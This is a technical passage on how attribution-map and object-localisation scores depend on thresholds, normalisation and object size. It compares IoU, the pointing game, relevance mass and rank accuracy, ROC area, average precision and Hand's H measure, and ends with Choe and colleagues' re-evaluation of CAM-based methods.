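The best threshold depends on how well the map performs, which is one reason why a shared cut-off can't be fair to every method. This is easiest to see for IoU. Suppose the detected region shares $I$ pixels with the mask, and the two together cover $U$ pixels. Lowering the threshold admits a group of $x$ object pixels and $y$ background pixels. The object pixels were already part of the union, so the new IoU is

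$$\frac{I + x}{U + y}, \qquad \text{which is higher than } \frac{I}{U} \text{ exactly when } \frac{x}{y} > \frac{I}{U} .$$

Adding a group of pixels raises the IoU if the group's ratio of object pixels to background pixels exceeds the current IoU. At a threshold of 0.9, map B has an IoU of 3/4. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 adds a background pixel and reduces the IoU to 3/5. Lowering it to 0.5 adds an object pixel and raises the IoU to 4/5. Adding the last five background pixels reduces it to 4/10. The best region would include the pixel at 0.5 and exclude the one at 0.6, but no threshold can select this region.

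Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove a general version of this result. They study the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for any classifier that gives each item a numerical score. With $tp$ for correct detections, $fp$ for false alarms and $fn$ for misses,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,tp}{2\,tp + fp + fn}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{tp}{tp + fp + fn} = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1} .$$

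IoU rises whenever F1 does, so the same threshold maximises both for a single image or for pooled pixels. The best decision rule labels items with a given score positive exactly when the odds that such an item is positive are at least equal to the IoU the rule achieves.

If scores are calibrated, 30% of the pixels that score 0.3 lie on the object, and likewise for every other score. The best threshold for F1 is then half the highest achievable F1, so it never exceeds 0.5. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) gives the corresponding limit for F-scores that weight recall differently from precision. With a weight of $b$, the best threshold is at most $1/(1 + b^2)$. This limit is 0.5 for the ordinary F1 score, where $b = 1$, and 0.2 for $b = 2$, which puts more weight on recall.

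Two calibrated methods with best F1 scores of 0.9 and 0.6 would reach them at thresholds of 0.45 and 0.30. A preset threshold of 0.45 would give the better method its best score and keep the other below its best. Attribution maps aren't calibrated (for example, every pixel scored 0.3 in map A lies on the object), so these thresholds don't apply to them. The rule about odds still applies because it makes no assumption about what the scores mean.

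The best threshold also depends on the rest of the test set. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% probability of being positive. If this is the highest probability in the batch, the best rule accepts the item. If the batch is large and all the other items have a probability of 50%, the best F1 is close to 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and the rule rejects the item. Similarly, removing the difficult pictures from a test set can change which pixels count as detected in the remaining pictures.

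*Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) tests threshold tuning on an artificial data set of 100,000 examples, few of them positive, where the highest possible F1 is 67.5%. Without tuned thresholds, the best classifier reached 58.0%. With them, two types of support vector machine reached 67.5%, but logistic regression reached only 56.5% because its scores didn't follow the shape of the data. Tuning corrects scores that are too high or too low overall, but not scores that rank examples in the wrong order, which is why map B stays at 0.83.

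A map can have the wrong order even when the explanation method is correct. Choe and colleagues consider an ideal map that gives each patch of a picture the exact probability of the label "duck" given that patch. They prove that a threshold can turn this map into the correct mask only if every part of the duck is at least as strong a sign of "duck" as every part of the background. Many photographs of ducks show a lot of water and little of the feet, so water can be a stronger sign of "duck" than feet are. The ideal map then resembles map B, with some background above some of the object, and optimal detection gives it a lower score even though it reports the evidence correctly.

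### Why thresholds chosen with the masks are optimistic

An oracle threshold, chosen because it scores highest on the test images, has a different bias. Each threshold's score depends partly on which images happen to be in the test set, so picking the highest score favours thresholds that were lucky. The chosen threshold therefore tends to score higher on the test set than it would on new images. The size of this bias depends on whether the researcher chooses one threshold for the whole test set or a separate one for each image.

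Let $S_n(\tau)$ be the IoU of image $n$ at threshold $\tau$. For a test set of $N$ images,

$$\max_\tau \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} S_n(\tau) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_\tau S_n(\tau) .$$

The left side uses the best single threshold for the data set, and the right side uses the best threshold for each image. The right side can't be lower, because the data-set threshold is one of the options for each image.

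Contour detectors, which find the outlines of things in a picture, also give each pixel a strength that has to be thresholded. *Contour Detection and Hierarchical Image Segmentation* (2010) turns the output of any contour detector into a hierarchy of regions, and the user has to choose a level there too. Researchers in contour detection often report both the score with one threshold for the whole data set, called the optimal data-set scale (ODS), and the score with the best threshold for each image, called the optimal image scale (OIS). Few comparisons of attribution maps report both, although doing so would show how much each method depends on adjusting the threshold for each picture.

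Part of the gap between the two is real, because a separate threshold for each image corrects for any differences in contrast between a method's maps. The rest is luck, which can raise the score of even a map without any information. Suppose the ten pixels of the example get ten different scores at random. Marking the whole image gives an IoU of 0.40, and no other single threshold does better on average. If the researcher instead picks the best threshold for each image after looking at its mask, the IoU rises to 0.49, averaged over all 210 ways the four object pixels can fall in the ranking. A constant map is just as uninformative, but it stays at 0.40 because the only region it can produce is the whole image.

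This advantage shrinks in large pictures if the pixels' random scores are independent, because chance variation then averages out within each picture. But the pixels of a smooth map aren't independent. A Grad-CAM map enlarged from a 14 by 14 grid starts with only 196 values, however many pixels it ends up with. Per-image oracle thresholds may therefore raise the scores of smooth maps more than those of grainy ones, even when both find the object equally well.

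For a single threshold, the luck averages out over the test set. Suppose the IoU at any given threshold has a standard deviation of 0.2 between images, and the researcher tries 100 thresholds. If the errors of the averages are roughly normal, the expected overestimate is at most

$$\frac{0.2 \sqrt{2 \ln 100}}{\sqrt{N}} \approx \frac{0.61}{\sqrt{N}} .$$

The calculated overestimate is 0.12 for 25 images, 0.02 for 1,000 and 0.006 for 10,000. The true overestimate is usually smaller, because neighbouring thresholds select almost the same pixels and so have similar chance errors. When each image has its own threshold, adding more images makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce the overestimate.

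Tuning the threshold on images outside the test set removes this bias. Choe and colleagues choose a method's settings on a separate set of labelled images and forbid repeated checks on the test images. For their box score, however, they pick the threshold on the test images. This should matter little with their 10,000 ImageNet test images, but on a medical data set with a few dozen scans, the same practice could produce a difference as large as the ones that papers report between methods.

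Lipton and colleagues describe a more severe version of the problem, which they call a winner's curse. If a classifier's scores are pure noise, the best strategy is to accept every item, which gives an F1 of $2b/(1 + b)$, where $b$ is the share of positive items. But with probability $b$, the highest-scoring item happens to be positive. A threshold that accepts only this item then looks better than accepting everything if there are fewer than $(1 - b)/b^2$ items, which is about 9,900 when 1% of the items are positive.

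They also simulated this with 10,000 runs for each share of positives and a million items in each run. Accepting everything was always correct, but as positives became rarer, the chosen threshold switched from accepting nearly everything to accepting nearly nothing, so the error can span the whole range of thresholds. When the score is accuracy instead of F1, the chance of picking a wrong threshold falls exponentially as the number of items grows, and the likely errors are small. For attribution maps, the risk is greatest when the objects are small and there are few masks.

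### How the size of the object affects IoU

A threshold of 0 marks every pixel, so the IoU equals the object's share of the picture. Any map's best-threshold IoU is therefore at least this share, even if the map is noise or belongs to a different picture. In the ten-pixel example, this minimum is 0.40. When a researcher uses one threshold for a whole data set and averages the IoU over the images, the minimum is the average share. Both minimums hold only if the search includes thresholds low enough to mark every pixel. If the search starts at 0.2, the best IoU it finds can be lower.

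Smaller random selections also do better on larger objects. If the object fills a share $p$ of a picture with many pixels, and a map marks a random share $q$ of them, then

$$\text{IoU} \approx \frac{pq}{p + q - pq} ,$$

which rises with both $p$ and $q$. The detection score behaves differently. A random selection has a TDR of about $q$ and a TAR of about $1 - q$, whatever the size of the object.

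| Object's share of the picture | IoU, everything marked | IoU, random half marked | Detection score, everything marked | Detection score, random half marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.25 |

An IoU of 0.45 is a strong result for an object that fills 5% of the picture, but if the object fills 60%, marking the whole picture would score higher. Scores from data sets with different object sizes are therefore not comparable, even for the same method and threshold rule.

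Lipton and colleagues prove the corresponding result for F1: when a classifier gives every item the same score, the best threshold accepts them all. They also saw this in practice when they trained a model to tag medical articles with 26,853 subject terms and set a separate threshold for each term to maximise the average F1. The model had learned almost nothing about some rare terms, yet it assigned several of them, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The threshold for "Platypus" was about 0.0002, against 0.458 for "Humans", which the model predicted well. A per-image oracle threshold can likewise mark most of a picture when the attribution map gives no better way to raise the IoU.

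Methods tested on the same pictures have the same floor, but object size can still affect their ranking. Suppose one method always marks 40% of the picture, covering as much of the object as possible, and another always marks 10%, all inside the object. On objects that fill 40% of the picture, the first method has an IoU of 1.00 and the second 0.25. On objects that fill 10%, the scores are reversed, so the ranking depends on whether the data set has more large objects or more small ones.

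How scores are averaged determines which object sizes count most. Lipton and colleagues compare a label that applies to half of the items with one that applies to a tenth. Accepting every item for both labels gives F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.18, an average of 0.42. Perfect predictions for the rare label alone raise the average to 0.84, compared with 0.59 for the common label alone. Averaging IoU over images has the same effect. If one object fills half of its image and another fills a tenth, marking every pixel gives an average IoU of 0.30. A perfect map for the small object alone raises this to 0.75, compared with 0.55 for the large one. Pooling the pixels of all images would instead give more weight to the large object.

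Box-based scores also have a floor, which depends on the object's position as well as its size. Choe and colleagues measure this floor with a map that depends on neither the image nor the model, a round blob that is brightest at the centre of the frame and fades outwards. With the best threshold, its box is correct for 52.5% of their ImageNet test images, because photographers tend to put large objects in the middle. They note that the blob's width does not affect this figure. A wider blob has higher values away from the centre, but the best threshold rises with them and selects the same circle.

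## What threshold-free scores measure

A researcher can avoid picking a threshold by scoring only the order of the pixels, by comparing the total attribution inside and outside the object, or by averaging over many thresholds. Which map ranks higher still depends on the score used. The table gives six of these scores for maps A and B from the previous section, where the object covers four of ten pixels. Map A gives the object pixels 1.0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 and every background pixel 0.1. Map B gives the object pixels 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, one background pixel 0.6 and the other five 0.1.

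The last two columns are for altered versions of map A. In one, the three weaker object pixels rise from 0.3 to 0.95. In the other, one background pixel rises from 0.1 to 10, and dividing by the new maximum shrinks all the other values.

| Score | Map A | Map B | A, object pixels raised to 0.95 | A, one background pixel raised to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | hit | hit | miss |
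| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| ROC area | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Average precision | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| IoU averaged over thresholds | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

Raising the values of the three object pixels doesn't change the pixels' ranking, so the scores that use only the ranking stay the same. But map A's averaged IoU more than doubles, from well below map B's to well above it.

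### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game, in which a map scores a hit if its highest pixel lies on an object of the category in question. For each category,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}},$$

and the final score is the mean over categories. They argue that the game compares different kinds of maps more fairly because it needs so little processing. They did make two adjustments, though. They blurred the maps of three methods that tend to give sparse, noisy maps, which slightly improved their results. They also widened every target by 15 pixels, because CAM's maps were only 7 cells across on the shorter side. For an object of 10 by 10 pixels, this margin makes the target about 16 times as large.

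A map that is zero everywhere except at one object pixel also scores a hit, so the pointing game doesn't measure how much of the object a map covers. Zhang and colleagues tested a plain version of their method and a contrastive one, which, for an elephant, subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant". With the network GoogLeNet, the contrastive version scored 85.1% in the pointing game on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, and the plain version 79.3%. But when they used the maps to draw boxes on ImageNet photographs, the contrastive maps gave a wrong box for 57.0% of the images and the plain maps for 38.7%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the contrastive maps usually highlight only the most distinctive part of an object. Tuning the box threshold didn't help, because the best value for these maps was zero, the lowest in the search.

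Large objects in the middle of the picture make the pointing game easy. Always pointing at the centre scores 69.5% on PASCAL VOC and 27.7% on COCO. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output score back through the network layer by layer, scored 68.1% on PASCAL VOC with one of the networks, slightly below the centre guess. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report results for pictures in which the target category fills less than a quarter of the frame and at least one other category is present. On these PASCAL VOC pictures, the centre guess falls to 42.6%, and the contrastive version's lead over the centre guess grows from 15.6 to 29.7 points.

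### Relevance mass accuracy

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, object to IoU because it favours maps that cover the whole object, while a network may rely on only part of it. They propose two scores that require most of the attribution to lie on the object but don't require the map to match its outline. Their test uses a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 geometric solids. If the question is what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, the mask is the sphere.

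Relevance mass accuracy is the share of a map's total that falls inside the object:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum a_i m_i}{\sum a_i} .$$

The share of a map's attribution that falls inside the object mask is the equivalent of precision for a continuous map. The energy-based pointing game, which Nguyen and colleagues used to compare explanations for object detectors, is the same score with a box instead of a mask. A map scores 1.00 if all its attribution lies on the object, even on a single pixel, so missing parts of the object does not lower the score.

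Multiplying a map by a positive number doesn't change its mass accuracy, but most other rescalings do. Maps A and B nearly tie, at 0.76 and 0.75. Subtracting the minimum of 0.1 from every pixel, as min-max normalisation does, gives 1.00 and 0.85. Squaring the original values gives 0.95 and 0.88, while taking their square roots gives 0.58 and 0.60, which puts B ahead.

Gradient methods give one value for each of a pixel's three colour channels, so researchers must choose how to combine them. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways and found that the squared length of the vector of three values worked best for mass accuracy, while the largest of the three worked best for rank accuracy. Squaring the length gives strong pixels a larger share of the total but doesn't change the order of the pixels.

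Mass accuracy is also sensitive to outliers. In the last column of the table above, a single background pixel holds most of the attribution and reduces map A's mass accuracy to 0.15, while its rank accuracy falls only to 0.75. Arras and colleagues found that mass accuracy varied more between questions than rank accuracy did, and they also explain this by its sensitivity to outliers.

### Rank accuracy as a per-image threshold

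Relevance rank accuracy takes the $K$ highest pixels, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the mask, and computes the share of them that lie on the object:

$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|\text{top } K \text{ pixels} \cap \text{object}|}{K} .$$

Computing rank accuracy amounts to setting a threshold for each image that keeps as many pixels as the mask contains. The detected region and the mask then have the same size, so precision and recall both equal the rank accuracy, $r$, and the IoU is $r/(2 - r)$. For map B, $r$ is 0.75 and the IoU is 0.60.

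Rank accuracy's threshold is an oracle threshold because it requires the mask, but it uses only the mask's size, not its position, so it may not be the best threshold. Map B, for example, reaches an IoU of 0.80 if its five highest pixels count as detected. Choosing the best threshold for each image can also raise a map's score by luck, and rank accuracy avoids most of this effect. In the ten-pixel example, a random order has an average rank accuracy of 0.40, which is the object's share of the picture.

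Rank accuracy, however, gives the method the object's size. The centred blob from the previous section has a rank accuracy of 1.00 for any centred disc, whether the disc fills 5% of the picture or 60%. A person who sees only the blob can't tell which disc it is supposed to mark. High rank accuracy therefore doesn't mean that a user without masks could recover the object's outline. The formula also assumes that no two pixels have the same value. If the cut falls within one of LIME's uniform patches, the result can depend on how the software breaks ties.

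High mass accuracy doesn't guarantee high rank accuracy. Arras and colleagues also scored the maps against a mask of all the objects in the scene. Integrated Gradients, excitation backprop and LRP each placed more than 90% of their attribution on objects, but the lower bound on their rank accuracies was only 72%. This can happen when a few strong pixels hold most of the attribution, because the weaker pixels add little to the total but still take up places in the top $K$.

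Neither score removes the need to tune. Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the benchmark itself, and the settings made a large difference. Integrated Gradients had a mass accuracy of 0.71 with the average colour of the training images as its baseline, but only 0.27 with the usual black one. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the noise level and number of copies that its inventors suggest. Using the masks to choose settings favours methods with many settings to try, just as an oracle threshold favours maps that need a threshold.

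### ROC area and average precision

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true detection rate against the false-alarm rate, which is one minus TAR, as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen object pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen background pixel, with ties counting as half. Writing $O$ for the object pixels and $\bar{O}$ for the background pixels,

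$$\text{ROC area} = \frac{1}{|O|\,|\bar{O}|} \sum_{i \in O} \sum_{j \in \bar{O}} \left( \mathbf{1}[a_i > a_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbf{1}[a_i = a_j] \right).$$

Map B has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. Only one is in the wrong order, the object pixel at 0.5 and the background pixel at 0.6, so the area is 23/24, or about 0.96. A constant map has an area of 0.5.

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, the extended version of their earlier paper, define it for pixels as

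$$\text{average precision} = \sum_l \text{precision}(\tau_l)\, \big[\text{recall}(\tau_l) - \text{recall}(\tau_{l-1})\big],$$

with thresholds running from high to low. Without ties, this is the mean of the precisions at the positions of the object pixels. For map B, precision is 1 at the first three object pixels and 4/5 at the last one, which gives 0.95.

Average precision penalizes mistakes near the top of the order more than ROC area does. Suppose an image has four object pixels and six background pixels. In one map, a single background pixel ranks above all four object pixels. In another, four background pixels rank above only the last object pixel. Both maps have four wrong pairs, so both have an ROC area of 0.83, and both have a rank accuracy of 0.75. But average precision is 0.68 for the first map and 0.88 for the second. The pointing game also counts the first map as a miss and the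 second as a hit.

Both scores stay the same if we apply a strictly increasing function to all the values in an image's map. Neither score therefore depends on whether a person could see the object in the heat map. Map A gets 1.00 on both, although it shows one bright dot and the rest is faint.

Whether this property holds for a whole test set depends on how the researcher combines the images. Averaging one score per image keeps it. Pooling the pixels, as Choe and colleagues do for their PxAP score, also compares pixels from different images, and normalising each image separately can change how those pixels rank against each other. Two images in the previous section have maps with the same pattern at different strengths: 1.0 on the object and 0.3 on the background in one, 0.25 and 0.075 in the other. Each map has an average precision of 1.00 by itself. If each object covers four of ten pixels,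 pooling the raw scores gives 0.79, because the background in the first image scores higher than the object in the second. Dividing each map by its own maximum before pooling brings the average precision back to 1.00.

### IoU averaged over thresholds

The averaged IoU uses the values themselves. For a map normalised to the range from 0 to 1,

$$\text{averaged IoU} = \int_0^1 \text{IoU}(\tau)\, d\tau = \sum_l \text{IoU}(v_l)\,(v_l - v_{l+1}),$$

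where $v_1 = 1$ is the highest value in the map, $v_2$ the next highest and so on, down to a final value of 0. Each possible region counts in proportion to the gap between its lowest pixel value and the next value down. Map A recovers the object exactly, but only for thresholds above 0.1 and up to 0.3, so its perfect IoU has a weight of 0.2. Its brightest pixel alone, with an IoU of 0.25, has a weight of 0.7. Adding the whole picture, with an IoU of 0.40 and a weight of 0.1, gives 0.42.

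ROC area and average precision also average over thresholds, but they weight the thresholds by pixel counts. ROC area averages the detection rate over thresholds at the values of the background pixels, and average precision averages the precision over thresholds at the values of the object pixels. Changing the pixel values without changing their order moves the thresholds with them, so both scores stay the same. The averaged IoU spaces its thresholds evenly along the scale, as the naive rule does, so it has the same bias toward values near 0 and 1.

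Changing the contrast of attribution maps can reverse their ranking by averaged IoU. If a researcher caps maps A and B at 0.3 and divides by 0.3, A's averaged IoU rises from 0.42 to 0.80, while B's stays at 0.67. A has the larger ROC area before and after the change, although B's falls from 0.96 to 0.92 because capping creates ties.

*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, a study of skin lesions, introduces the version called AUC-IoU. It computes the IoU at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the curve. It doesn't divide the area by the width of the range, so the highest possible score is 0.9, and a map with the same IoU at every threshold scores 10% below that IoU. Maps A and B have AUC-IoU scores of 0.39 and 0.64. AUC-IoU removes the choice of a single threshold, but researchers who use it to compare methods should state the normalisation and check whether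 changing the contrast alters the ranking.

### Small objects

ROC area can be close to 1 even when a map highlights the wrong thing. Like TAR, it measures false alarms against the whole background, which is large when the object is small. Average precision measures them as a share of the detected pixels, so the rest of the background doesn't affect it. Adding a margin of 90 pixels with the value 0 to map B raises its ROC area from 0.96 to 0.997, but leaves its average precision at 0.95 and its rank accuracy at 0.75.

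The next table describes a picture of 10,000 pixels in which 1% of the background ranks above the entire object and the rest ranks below it.

| Object's share of the picture | Object pixels | Background pixels ranked above them | ROC area | Average precision | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 500 | 95 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 80 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
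| 40% | 4,000 | 60 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

In the first row, the brightest region is about as large as the object and lies entirely outside it. A viewer would say the map had highlighted something else, yet its ROC area is 0.99. Average precision is more informative here, but it isn't comparable between objects of different sizes, because a random ordering of the pixels has an average precision close to the object's share of the picture. The ROC area of a random ordering averages 0.5 for any object size.

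Target size can also change which method ranks first. When Arras and colleagues included all the questions their network answered correctly, Integrated Gradients had a mass accuracy of 0.71 and plain gradients 0.49. When they kept only targets of at least 1,000 pixels, plain gradients were slightly ahead, at 0.82 to 0.80. A constant map's mass accuracy equals the target's share of the picture, but this is only 0.06 for a 1,000-pixel target in their 128-by-128 pictures, so the larger share probably explains little of the rise. Arras and colleagues point out that the restriction also removes partly hidden objects, so the remaining questions are easier for the network.

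The next table compares the six scores for a single image.

| Score | Effect of a strictly increasing rescaling | Annotation needed | Effect of object size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | None | Box or mask | Large central objects are easy to hit |
| Mass accuracy | Can change, except when multiplying by a constant | Box or mask | A constant map scores the object's share |
| Rank accuracy | None | Mask, including its size for the cut | A random order scores the object's share on average |
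| ROC area | None | Mask | A random order averages 0.5 for any size, but false alarms hardly count when the object is small |
| Average precision | None | Mask | A random order scores roughly the object's share |
| Averaged IoU | Can change | Mask | A map that marks everything scores the object's share |

A box can replace the mask in any of these scores, but background inside the box then counts as object. This distorts the pointing game least, because that score depends on only one pixel.

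### Hand's objection to ROC area

ROC area comes from the evaluation of classifiers. In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) objects to its use there because the relative weight it gives to false positives and false negatives changes from one classifier to another. His argument also applies to attribution maps, where the items to classify are pixels.

Let $c$ be the cost of missing an object pixel and $1 - c$ the cost of a false alarm, so that $c = 0.8$ means that a miss is four times as bad. If the object fills a share $p$ of the picture, the loss at threshold $\tau$ is

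$$c\,p\,\big(1 - \text{TDR}(\tau)\big) + (1 - c)(1 - p)\big(1 - \text{TAR}(\tau)\big).$$

For each $c$, some threshold minimizes this loss. In the simplest case, background pixels make up a share $c$ of the pixels whose value equals that threshold. A user who doesn't know $c$ can average the smallest loss over many values of $c$, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Hand shows that if each threshold's weight is the share of pixels with that value, this average equals $2p(1-p)(1 - \text{ROC area})$. But these weights depend on the map, so two maps with the same ROC area can be scored under quite different assumptions about how bad a miss is.

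Maps C and D show what this means. Each has only two values, and the object covers 400 of 1,000 pixels.

| | Pixels with the high value | Pixels with the low value | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map C | 350 object, 150 background | 50 object, 450 background | 0.81 |
| Map D | 250 object, 0 background | 150 object, 600 background | 0.81 |

If both errors are equally bad, D is better, with 150 errors against 200. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, C is better, with a total penalty of 350 against 600. The equal ROC areas come from weighting these cases differently for C and D. Half of C's pixels have the low value, and 90% of those are background, so half of the weight goes to the case where a miss is nine times as bad. For D, three quarters of the weight goes to the case where a miss is four times as bad, and the last quarter to the case where a miss has no penalty. Hand compares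 this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres and comparing the numbers.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, gives every classifier the same weights. By default they are proportional to $c(1 - c)$, so extreme costs have little influence. The average loss is then rescaled so that a perfect classifier scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0. With these weights, D scores 0.53 and C scores 0.41. But Hand also suggests weights proportional to $c^3(1 - c)$ for cases where misses are more serious, and with these C scores 0.47 and D scores 0.44. The H measure makes the weights explicit, but the choice of weights can still determine which map scores higher.

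Hand calls his default partly arbitrary, and critics have objected to it. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) rejects as arbitrary his assumptions about the relative severity of errors, and notes that the H measure no longer has a clear baseline for chance performance. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, repeat the objection to ROC area and propose a new default for data in which one class is rare. In the notation above, its weights peak at $c = 1 - p$, so for an object that fills 1% of the picture, the most heavily weighted case is one in which a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) answer further questions about the measure's coherence and the choice of weights.

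The most direct reply is by Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They point out that the objection leaves the ranking interpretation untouched. The probability that an object pixel outranks a background pixel means the same thing for every map. They also trace the varying weights to Hand's assumption that users always choose the best threshold for their costs, which they consider too optimistic. If users instead set the threshold at the value of a randomly chosen item, and all cost ratios are equally likely, the expected loss is

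$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1 - \text{ROC area}}{2},$$

where the costs are adjusted for the sizes of the two classes. The same formula holds for every classifier. Even a perfect ranking has a loss of 1/4, because many of the randomly chosen thresholds are bad ones.

The ranking interpretation justifies using ROC area to measure whether an attribution map ranks the object above the background, but not to measure the quality of the masks that users would get by thresholding. Few people would set a threshold to the score of a random pixel. Flach and colleagues also mention spreading thresholds evenly over the scale, which makes the expected loss depend on the mean score of each class, the same two means that the naive detection score uses.

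Hand proposed fixed weights for thresholds in 2005, but by 2009 he thought they were not enough, because the same threshold can correspond to different misclassification costs in different classifiers. The same objection applies to the naive score and the averaged IoU, which both give every threshold equal weight. For example, a threshold of 0.4 selects only one of the four object pixels in map A, but all four and one background pixel in map B.

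## Re-evaluations on photographs

Weakly supervised object localisation means finding objects in pictures with a network trained only on image labels, usually by thresholding its activation map. Researchers in this field have re-run each other's methods on thousands of photographs with known bounding boxes, so their results show how much thresholds and normalisation matter in practice.

The usual baseline is CAM, which tends to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a bird's head. Five later methods, published between 2017 and 2019, try to make the maps cover more of it:

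- Hide-and-Seek (HaS) hides random patches of the training pictures.
- ACoL erases the highest-scoring region inside the network, so that a second branch has to learn from the rest.
- SPG turns the network's own confident regions into extra training targets.
- ADL drops high-scoring regions at random during training.
- CutMix pastes patches of one training picture into another and mixes their labels.

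Choe and colleagues argued in 2020 that much of the steady progress in published results was illusory, partly because the papers had set their thresholds in different ways. The common score was top-1 localisation, which requires the right category and a box with an IoU of at least 0.5. The reported score rose from 49.4% for CAM to 62.3% for ADL on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

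### The case against a fixed threshold

The papers' thresholding rules were hard to compare. CAM used 20% of the map's maximum. The HaS threshold came from inspecting a few example pictures, and the SPG threshold came from a search over a grid of values. The CutMix paper gives a threshold of 0.15 after dividing by the maximum, but its code applies 0.15 after min-max normalisation. For a map with raw values from −0.1 to 0.4, the paper's rule keeps pixels above 0.06, while the code keeps those above −0.025.

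Choe and colleagues plotted box accuracy against the threshold for all six methods. The best threshold differed widely between data sets and networks, but the methods scored similarly at their best thresholds. ADL tended to give flatter maps than the other methods, and maps for OpenImages, a third collection of photographs, had sharper peaks than those for ImageNet. These results support their objection to preset thresholds.

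They replaced the preset threshold with the best one for each method. Let $s^{(n)}$ be the normalised map of image $n$, $B^{(n)}$ its true box, and $\text{box}(s^{(n)}, \tau)$ the box around the largest region at or above $\tau$. The box accuracy at a required overlap $\delta$ is

$$\text{BoxAcc}(\tau, \delta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\text{IoU}\big(\text{box}(s^{(n)}, \tau),\, B^{(n)}\big) \ge \delta\Big],$$

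and MaxBoxAcc is its highest value over all thresholds, with $\delta = 0.5$:

$$\text{MaxBoxAcc}(\delta) = \max_\tau \text{BoxAcc}(\tau, \delta).$$

MaxBoxAccV2, the revised version, draws a box around every region, counts the best match with any true box, and averages over three levels of overlap:

$$\text{MaxBoxAccV2} = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{\delta \in \{0.3,\, 0.5,\, 0.7\}} \max_\tau \text{BoxAccV2}(\tau, \delta).$$

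Each level of overlap has its own best threshold. The score does not penalize extra boxes, so a map that breaks into many pieces has many chances to match the true box.

For data sets with masks, they pool the pixels of many images before computing precision and recall. With $T^{(n)}$ for the set of object pixels in image $n$ and $D^{(n)}(\tau)$ for the pixels at or above the threshold,

$$\text{PxPrec}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_n |D^{(n)}(\tau) \cap T^{(n)}|}{\sum_n |D^{(n)}(\tau)|}, \qquad \text{PxRec}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_n |D^{(n)}(\tau) \cap T^{(n)}|}{\sum_n |T^{(n)}|}.$$

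PxAP is the average precision computed from these two quantities. The later version of the study computes it for each category and takes the mean.

### Later methods against plain CAM

Choe and colleagues divided each data set into three parts to give every method the same help. The networks learned from the training images, which had only category labels. The researchers chose each method's settings using the tuning images, which had boxes or masks.

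| Data set | Training images | Tuning images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | about 1.2 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| CUB | 5,994 | 1,000 | 5,794 |
| OpenImages | 29,819 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

They ran every method on three networks (VGG, InceptionV3 and ResNet50) and tried 30 random settings for each combination of method, network and data set. This took about 9,000 hours of GPU time, although they used only a tenth of the ImageNet training images during the search. The next table shows CAM's scores and how many points each other method differs from CAM, averaged over the three networks, after min-max normalisation.

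| Method | ImageNet (MaxBoxAccV2) | CUB (PxAP) | OpenImages (PxAP) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| HaS | +0.2 | −1.9 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| ACoL | −1.2 | −5.5 | −4.2 | −3.7 |
| SPG | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| ADL | −0.7 | −1.2 | −3.3 | −1.8 |
| CutMix | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

Averaged over networks, the only improvement over CAM is 0.2 points, for HaS on ImageNet, but results vary widely between networks. On the bird dataset CUB, HaS scores 4.9 points below CAM with InceptionV3 but 3.5 points above it with ResNet50. A paper that tested only ResNet50 on CUB could have accurately reported a clear gain.

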